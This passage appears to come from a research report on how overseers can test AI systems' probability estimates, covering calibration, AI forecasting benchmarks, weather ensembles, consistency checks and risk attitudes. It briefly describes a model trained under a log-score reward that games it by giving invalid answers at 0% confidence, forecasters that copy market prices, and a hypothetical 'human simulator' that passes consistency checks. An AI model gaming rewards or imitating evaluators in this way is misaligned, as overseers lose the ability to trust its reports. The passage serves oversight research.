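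Early work relied on output probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. When they put multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the probabilities the larger models gave to the answer letters were close to calibrated. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and read off the probability it gave to "True". This worked better when they first showed the model several other answers it had produced. They also trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they would answer it correctly, but these predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

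Further training can make a model's output probabilities less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error of 0.007 on a set of exam questions before the model was trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences, and 0.074 afterwards. Output probabilities can also mislead when a model writes a chain of thought. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model states it, so the probability of the stated answer can be close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky.

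An evaluator can ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than output probabilities, often with about half the error. But when Phan and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on the expert-written questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, all of them had calibration errors above 70 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 answered only about 8% correctly. That result exaggerates the problem, because the organisers had kept only questions that earlier models got wrong, and almost any forecaster would look overconfident on questions selected that way. Still, it shows that a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may not lower its stated confidence enough on unusually hard ones.

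Repeated answers are hard to compare because a model can word the same answer in different ways. Rudner and Toner point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct answers to one question, though each requires the model to predict different words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped answers by meaning. A second model puts two answers in the same group if it judges that each implies the other. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Ten different wordings of "Paris" form one group, so their entropy is 0, whereas counting each wording separately would give 2.3. If eight answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the entropy is 0.5.

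Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.79. Entropy without the grouping scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The method catches answers that a model makes up differently each time, but not errors that it repeats consistently. It also depends on how the second model decides which answers mean the same thing. If the grid adviser described ten different dangers in ten answers, a second model without the adviser's categories might group them all under "cascade", and the method would then register no uncertainty.

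To turn semantic entropy into a probability, someone has to check how often answers with a given entropy are correct. The other two methods need the same check.

### Training a model to report its uncertainty

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt doesn't increase the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

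If the model's answer has a chance p of being right and it reports p honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which is p². This rises with p, so the model gains by finding better answers as well as by being honest about them. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is also proper. But under that score, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.31, while it would get exactly 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the logarithmic penalty having no limit, whereas the Brier penalty can never exceed 1.

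Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task of predicting which of several options would come next. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon chose an invalid option nearly every time and reported 0% confidence, so it was almost perfectly calibrated despite having zero accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.22. Reporting 34.4% confidence for every answer would have scored about the same, so the model had learned how often it was right but little about which answers were right.

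The main experiments used harder questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the new reward, with almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration also improved on tasks unlike those in training, but less. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the confidence a model states both during its reasoning and with its answer. These methods, like training for honesty, need questions whose answers the overseer can check.

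### AI forecasters against people

Questions about the future are a stricter test than exam questions because a model can't have seen the answers in training. *ForecastBench* (2024) set up a continuing test with questions that resolve from a week to six months later. Some are about the next values in public data series, such as share prices. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their probabilities. The test compares models with a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

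The gap between language models and superforecasters then narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the same institute, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 points, about a year's progress for the models, and projected parity for November 2026. According to the institute's July 2026 analysis, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, parity came sooner. Systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, and Cassi's ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

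"Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal skill. On ForecastBench's index, 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect, according to Epoch AI. The superforecasters still led with 69.3 in a July 2026 ranking reported by Lightning Rod, a firm whose own model scored 67.7.

Critics have found flaws in the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answer later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, which it says becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their method. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

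Some AI systems will also beat the human score by chance, because new ones enter ForecastBench every two weeks, as one superforecaster points out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did by April.

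The most serious problem for an overseer is that a system can copy the market's forecast. ForecastBench shows systems the current market price for market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked every one with enough resolved market questions. It found that 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it by more than chance allows for so many comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A good score on market questions may therefore reflect the judgement of the people who set the price, and an overseer can't rely on such people for questions that only the AI understands.

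The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, because both sides answer the same questions in the same season. It pits a team of the ten best AI bots against ten professional forecasters, called Pros, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. An average score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the record so far.

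| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Did the Pros win by more than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 2026 results are close to a tie, but the spring season had only 99 questions, so the true difference there could have been anywhere from about 5 points in the Pros' favour to 2 points in the bots' favour. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie holds for a selected few bots and not for AI forecasters in general.

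On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning one season against hundreds of entrants takes some luck, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. He now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance, which he doubted a year earlier, but he still finds them overconfident at times and prone to mistakes with probability.

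Together, these records make it likely that the best AI systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters on public questions that resolve within months. The records are weaker evidence of how accurate a single model is without search tools, combined forecasts or a market price.

### Weather forecasts

Meteorologists have gone furthest in trusting AI probabilities based on how well they match what happens. Weather services forecast with an ensemble, a set of perhaps fifty computer forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in random steps along the way. If ten of the fifty show heavy rain in Paris on Friday, the forecast chance is 20%. Traditional ensembles come from models that solve equations for the physics of the air, while AI models produce ensembles by learning from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, without being given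 concepts such as a cold front.

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on reconstructions of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018. GenCast uses the two most recent states of the atmosphere to refine random noise into a plausible state for twelve hours later. It repeats this step until the forecast covers fifteen days. Starting from different noise gives a different forecast, and these forecasts together form an ensemble.

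The team tested GenCast on 2019 weather against ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Their main measure extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. The tester picks a threshold, say 20°C, scores the ensemble's probability that the temperature will stay below it, and adds up the penalties over all thresholds. GenCast beat ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

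Meteorologists also check whether an ensemble is as uncertain as it should be. Fifty forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, sorted from lowest to highest, divide the range of possible temperatures into 51 intervals. Over many days, the actual temperature should fall in each interval equally often. It should fall outside all fifty forecasts only about 4% of the time, and if it does so more often, the ensemble is overconfident. GenCast did about as well as ENS on such checks. The European centre put its own AI ensemble into daily operation alongside the physics-based one in July 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

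AI models have had mixed results on extreme weather. For temperatures and winds beyond the 99th percentile of the historical record, GenCast again did better than ENS. But Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that a physics-based model beat leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated the extremes, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by a wider margin. These models gave single forecasts rather than probabilities, so the result doesn't directly show that AI ensembles are miscalibrated, but it is a reason to test the ensembles separately on record-breaking weather.

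In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all strong tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data and then tested it on the strongest ones. The model predicted weaker storms than those that occurred. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from storms in other basins.

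Weather is unusually well suited to building trust by scoring forecasts against outcomes. Forecasters get thousands of new outcomes every day, and the forecasts concern things that people already measure, even if the network's internal categories are strange.

### Rare, distant and ill-defined events

If an AI system's true failure rate is p, an overseer has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials. If she sees none, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below the value of p at which that chance is 5%, which is about 3/n. A thousand reconnections without a cascade therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 300 years on a grid with a hundred reconnections a year. If one trial failed, she would need about 47,000 trials in total.

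Mistakes about rare events also barely change average scores. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and a model's estimate is 1 in 10,000, the error adds less than a millionth to its expected Brier penalty, too little to show up on a leaderboard. But if the event would cause a $40 million loss, the expected loss based on the model's estimate is $4,000, when it is really $40,000. Engineers can provoke more failures in simulations, but they then need to know how often the simulated conditions occur in reality.

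ForecastBench's longest questions run for 180 days, and Metaculus settles a season's questions within months. A model that forecasts well over six months may not forecast well over ten years, and by the time the ten-year outcomes are known, developers will have replaced the model.

Changed conditions undermine even methods with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Rudner and Toner describe, can guarantee that 95 of 100 predicted ranges will contain the true value. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same process as the old ones, and users often can't tell when they no longer do. Combining several models helps in practice because their answers tend to differ on unfamiliar cases, but they can also all give the same wrong answer.

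An adviser's recommendations can limit which outcomes the engineers see. When they follow a refusal and leave the line disconnected, they never learn whether reconnecting it would have caused a cascade, so they see outcomes only for the cases that the adviser judged safe. Reconnecting in a random sample of the refused cases would provide some of the missing outcomes, but it could cause a blackout. The 2% is also a conditional forecast, because it concerns what would happen if the engineers reconnected the line. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers don't yet know how far the recent successes extend to conditional questions.

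Finally, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Even with experienced question writers, Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament. Engineers who have heard only "something like a cascade" can't write a rule for settling the forecast. They could instead ask the adviser to forecast something they can measure, such as whether more than 500 megawatts of supply will fail within an hour of reconnection. After enough reconnections, they would know how far to trust the adviser's probabilities for that event, but the score would leave out any damage the adviser foresees that the meters don't record.

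## Testing whether probabilities agree with one another

An overseer can catch some errors before she learns any outcomes. Suppose the adviser gives a 2% chance that reconnecting the line will lead to a cascade. In a separate session, the engineers ask for the chance that it will lead to a cascade before midnight, and the adviser answers 5%. Every cascade before midnight is a cascade, so the second figure shouldn't be larger than the first, and at least one of them is wrong.

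Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this sort of reasoning into a general method. The tester starts with questions that stand in some relation P that people can verify, such as one event being part of another. If P holds, the true answers must stand in a relation Q, such as the first being no larger than the second. If f(x) is the system's answer to question x, a consistent system satisfies

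P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

A system whose answers break Q has given at least one wrong answer, though the test doesn't show which one. The rules don't have to be about probabilities. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record. People who disagree about who deserves bail can still see that something is wrong with those decisions.

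### A superhuman chess engine

Chess engines play far better than any person, but an amateur who knows the rules can still check some facts about a position. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. It scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a score that is 0.25 higher means the chance of winning is 12.5 percentage points higher.

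The chess tests used four rules. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the expected result if there are no pawns, which move in only one direction, and no castling, a special move of the king and rook. Swapping the two sides' positions doesn't change it either, as long as the turn to move also passes to the other side. When a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result. Finally, a position should keep roughly the same score after the engine plays the move it considers best.

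| Rule | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The 0.6% in the first row is about 1,200 boards. It isn't directly comparable with the other rates, because the researchers generated the pawnless boards at random and took the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections, while the other positions came from master-level games. In one of those positions, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White go for checkmate.

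Leela's consistency improved slowly with more search. When the researchers increased the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 steps, the share of recommended moves that shifted the score by more than 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. The share that shifted it by more than 0.05 fell only from 19.5% to 6.5%.

Random sampling missed many of the worst failures, so the researchers also used a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards and favoured those whose scores changed most when the board was turned by 180°. It then combined and altered these boards and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. With 1,600 search steps per position, random sampling found score differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of boards, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. An overseer who samples at random may therefore see a low failure rate and miss large errors in unusual cases.

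A violation is not always a fault that a programmer can repair. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated an earlier study that had reported many violations in another engine, Stockfish. When they used positions from real games and deeper searches, Stockfish was much more consistent, and the differences disappeared once it searched each position deeply enough. They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines moves, and concluded that this was a feature of its search, not a bug. But an overseer has to act on the answer a system gives in the time available. In a position from a game by the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish searched 20 half-moves deep and gave White a lead of 0.66 pawns. When the researchers exchanged the sides, it gave the same player a decisive lead of 2.17 pawns.

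### Betting against a forecaster

For forecasts, the rules come from probability theory. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, and in 10.9% of cases its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. This result is now mainly of historical interest. They scored each rule on its own scale, so it was hard to tell whether breaking one rule was worse than breaking another.

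*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures violations of every rule by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. It treats each forecast as a price that the trader can move. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p receives ln p − ln q dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) dollars if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss. When the forecasts agree with one another, no set of moves guarantees a profit.

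Suppose a forecaster gives an event 60% and, in a separate session, gives its opposite 50%. The trader moves the first price to about 55.05% and the second to 44.95%. If the event happens, she loses 8.6 cents on the first price and gains 9.6 cents on the second. If it doesn't happen, she gains 11.7 cents on the first and loses 10.6 cents on the second. Either way she is about one cent ahead. In general, if the forecaster gives the event a probability a and its opposite a probability b, the largest profit she can guarantee is

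−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the profit is −2 ln(0.5477 + 0.4472), or about 0.010. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so this pair of forecasts narrowly fails.

The same gap gives the trader a larger sure profit when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but the trader's sure profit is 0.057. The threshold is still too lenient for the grid. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a cascade at 2% and the chance of no cascade at 96%, which implies a 4% chance of a cascade. The trader's profit is only about 0.0035, so the adviser passes. But the decision depends on which answer is right, because reconnecting has a lower expected cost than waiting if the chance is 2% but not if it is 4%.

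### Consistency as a sign of accuracy

Paleka and colleagues also asked whether forecasters that contradict themselves less are more accurate. They tested whether models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed ten consistency rules. The questions had known outcomes, which came after the models' training data ended. The researchers compared the violations with the models' Brier scores.

One of the best predictors of Brier scores was violation of the rule that the chance of one event, times the chance of a second event given the first, must equal the chance of both. These violations had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the simpler rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Across all ten rules, the trader's average profit had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49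 with the Brier score. These correlations arise partly because stronger models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on a general knowledge test had lower correlations, 0.55 and 0.38, but the study covered too few forecasters for the difference to be strong evidence.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a closer link in newer models. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. They gave 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a stock's returns over the previous 60 days. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges, putting each of the 14 questions in a separate session. They then computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked, this time at fixed prices.

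In one case, a model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either one. The last figure is 3.34 points higher than the sum of the first two. A trader who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the three bets is certain to gain 1.1 cents. An overseer can also use this profit to measure how far the answers are from agreement. A profit of 1.1 cents means that the model could make all its answers agree by changing each by at most 1.1 percentage points.

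The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual stock returns in training, which could have affected their accuracy scores. Andrews and Sarkar also used a variant of the questions to measure the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead. An overseer can therefore get some evidence about long-range forecasts years before she can score them.

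How the researchers asked the questions also affected the results. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent, and the worst of them raised the profit about tenfold. When the model answered all 14 questions at once, the profit fell almost to zero. It can apparently make its numbers agree when it produces them together, so a tester who wants to know how it judges single questions has to ask them separately. In five repetitions, 95% of its answers were identical, so randomness was not the main cause of the disagreements.

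The results also depend on how researchers get a probability out of a model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a test of the open model Qwen3.8-27B, reports a violation of 0.293 on events and their opposites when the researchers read the model's output probabilities, and 0.122 when the model stated a number.

### Using disagreement to find bad answers

A ranking of models helps someone who is choosing between them, but the engineers have to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked at this in seven models, using questions that a model can answer directly or by splitting them into cases. In one example, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the available records. The correct chance that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing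 if the paper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

If a model estimates a probability directly in one session and its component probabilities in others, the direct estimate should match the one calculated from the components. GPT-6.1 Sol's two figures differed by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Other models had larger gaps, though every model was nearly exact on simple calculations when given all the numbers. Potash asked some questions in three different wordings to distinguish gaps that change with the wording from gaps that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly varied around zero with the wording, while many of Gemini's persisted. Averaging repeated answers would therefore reduce GLM's errors more than Gemini's.

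Within every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when it was further from the figure the model built from cases, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is inevitable, because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. An overseer can still use the gap to decide which answers to check again, but not which of the two figures to trust. When the figures were far apart, the one built from cases was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

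Potash kept only questions where the event's probability was between 10% and 90%. The results therefore give little evidence about whether gaps would expose errors in a 2% forecast.

### What agreement leaves open

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is coherent but almost certainly wrong. An adviser that gives a cascade 20% and "no cascade" 80% is as coherent as one that gives 2% and 98%. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can also pass some checks without any knowledge. One that always answers 50% gives an event and its opposite a total of 100%, and gives the same answer to every rewording of a question. It would fail a check of the rule about conditional probabilities, because the probability it gives to two events both happening should be 50%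 of 50%, or 25%.

A human simulator, which answers what a human evaluator would believe, can be coherent too. If it works out every answer from the same model of a careful engineer, its answers will agree with one another about as well as the engineer's would. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might expose lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth, but a simulator has no made-up story to remember. People often contradict themselves, so a faithful imitation of a less careful evaluator might fail a consistency test. The overseer would then know that some answer was wrong, but not that the system was imitating anyone.

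Training a model on the checks makes them weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose 90% of good forecasters and 30% of bad ones pass a set of checks. Passing then triples the odds that a forecaster is good. If developers train all the forecasters on those checks until 99% of both groups pass, passing no longer changes the odds.

Experiments show that developers can improve coherence without improving accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaces its answers with the prices the trader would choose. The forecaster broke the rules chosen for this adjustment less often, but it didn't reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. Training for accuracy doesn't improve consistency on every rule either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model on forecasting questions cut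 the trader's profit by 15% overall but made the model's answers about events and their opposites less consistent.

Training for coherence may still be worthwhile. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), small models trained directly against a betting trader became much more coherent and more accurate about facts. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes adding a penalty for incoherence to training. An overseer who wants to keep using coherence checks as evidence would have to leave some rules out of training. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second system invent checks that it expects the forecaster to fail, though they propose this as a training method.

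### Rules that need few shared concepts

An overseer can write a rule only with concepts she has, which is a serious obstacle on the grid. Suppose the engineers reason that every cascade cuts off at least 500 megawatts, so a loss of that size must be at least as likely as a cascade. The adviser puts the chance of a cascade at 2% and the chance of losing at least 500 megawatts at 0.3%. These figures break the engineers' rule, but both may be right if the adviser's category of "cascade" also includes local outages and brief voltage swings. A violation proves an error only if the engineers and the adviser use the words in the same sense.

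The test can also miss a mismatch in concepts. The adviser might give "cascade" a probability of 2% and "no cascade" 98%, which agree because they add up to 100%, even though the engineers use "cascade" to mean a much rarer event. If the adviser has found a danger that the engineers have no concept for, the engineers can't say what else must be true if it occurs.

Some rules, however, need very little shared vocabulary. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see that a pawnless position keeps its value when the board is turned around, even without sharing Leela's concept of a good position. On the grid, the engineers could list the substations in a different order or give voltages in volts instead of kilovolts. If two parallel lines are identical, they could swap the lines' names throughout the data. The adviser's 2% should stay the same after each of these changes, even if nobody can say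 exactly which event it refers to.

Such tests can expose large errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless chess positions before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model scored the two versions of a position within three pawns of each other only 10.6% of the time. The models often wrongly called the rotated positions illegal.

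Exact symmetries are hard to find outside games, and even in chess some are only approximate. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one didn't, so the researchers relied on Stockfish to confirm that the two were nearly equivalent. Engineers have no such tool for the grid, where two lines built to the same design may have aged differently. Symmetry tests also miss any error that a system makes in both versions of a question. For example, an adviser that underestimates the danger tenfold will pass if it makes the same error when the lines are renamed.

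## Measuring attitudes to risk with choices between gambles

An adviser can give accurate and coherent probabilities and still act more cautiously, or more boldly, than its overseers want. An overseer can offer it gambles with stated odds to find out how much average payoff it will give up for safety. She might ask the adviser whether it prefers a sure $10 or a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, then repeat the question with a sure $20, $30 and so on. Economists call such a series a price list. The sure amount at which the adviser stops choosing the flip is its certainty equivalent, provided it believes the odds and expects to be paid.

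### From one choice to a risk attitude

If u is the agent's utility function, the certainty equivalent c of a gamble X is the amount for which

u(c) = E[u(X)],

where E means the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the CARA utility function, u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax), solving for c gives

c = −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aX)].

Suppose the coefficient a is 0.01 per dollar. For the $100 flip, the average of e^(−aX) is ½(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.684, so c is −100 ln 0.684, which is about $38. That is $12 less than the flip's average payoff, a difference economists call the risk premium. The attitude is constant because adding a fixed sum to every outcome adds the same sum to c. A flip between $1,000 and $1,100 is therefore worth about $1,038 to this agent.

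*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies price lists to recent models and divides each risk premium by the spread of the gamble, so that results can be compared across stakes and units. If the spread is the standard deviation, which is $50 for this flip, the result is 0.24.

A certainty equivalent of $38 doesn't show that the agent follows CARA. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, people judge gains and losses from a reference point, feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and give small probabilities too much weight. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak describes an agent that judges probabilities correctly but gives the chance of doing better than the worst outcome less weight than its probability. If this agent values money in proportion to the amount, it values a chance p of winning x dollars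 at r(p) × x, where r(p) is the weight it gives that chance. The table compares the CARA agent with a person who has the typical parameter values Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, and with an agent of Buchak's kind for which r(p) = p^1.4.

| Gamble | Average payoff | CARA, a = 0.01 | Prospect theory | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $38 | $37 | $38 |
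| 50% chance of $1,000 | $500 | $69 | $374 | $379 |
| 5% chance of $100 | $5 | $3.20 | $10 | $1.50 |

All three would answer almost any question about the first gamble the same way. For the 5% chance, the person described by prospect theory would pay twice the average payoff, while the other two would pay less than that average. An overseer who measured the grid adviser's caution with coin flips could therefore badly mispredict how it treats a 2% risk.

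A model's choices may also fit none of these formulas. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted CARA, prospect theory and several other formulas to the choices of small open models, then tested the fits on new choices. The best formula predicted 94% of the choices of an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1. For a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the best formula predicted only 60%, where guessing would get about 50%. Both versions had scored as "average" on a standard risk-tolerance questionnaire. A coefficient fitted to the second version would be of very little use for predicting its later choices. To guard against this problem, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checks whether a model's choices are transitive and meet similar conditions, as well as estimating its risk parameter.

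### Stated odds and lists of past payouts

People often choose differently when they learn a gamble's odds from experience rather than from a description. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, looked for a similar effect in 20 language models and compared them with 360 people. They built all their questions from three pairs of gambles. Some versions stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, and others listed 20 or 100 past payouts. They also changed the order of the options, turned gains into losses, and asked for different kinds of explanation.

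The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an agent that always takes the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5, and changing the order or wording often changed their choices. Neither group closely resembled people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

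When the leading models saw lists of payouts, they all became less likely to choose the option with the higher average payoff, whereas people became more likely to choose it. The conversational models shifted by far the most. This shift may not reflect a change in risk attitude, because the models had to estimate the odds from the list. If $100 appears 15 times in 20 payouts, the natural estimate is 75%, even if the true chance is 70%. Many models came closer to maximising the average payoff when the list had 100 payouts, which suggests that estimation explains part of the shift.

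Ge and colleagues also fitted two versions of prospect theory to the human choices. Both have a risk parameter, where 1 is neutral and lower values mean more aversion. The fitted value was 0.87 in one version and 0.04 in the other. Ignoring the distortion of probabilities, a person with the first value would pay $45 for the $100 flip, and a person with the second would pay far less than a cent. Yet the two versions fitted the choices about equally well. The first fitted people's erratic choices about losses as nearly random, while the second fitted the data with extreme aversion and distorted probabilities. An overseer who sees only the fitted value could mistake an effect of the chosen formula for a fact about the agent.

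### The St. Petersburg game

A model can also give a cautious answer without having a stable attitude to risk. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models with the St. Petersburg game, a centuries-old puzzle. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is half as likely as the one before but twice as large, so each adds $1 to the average payoff, which is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play.

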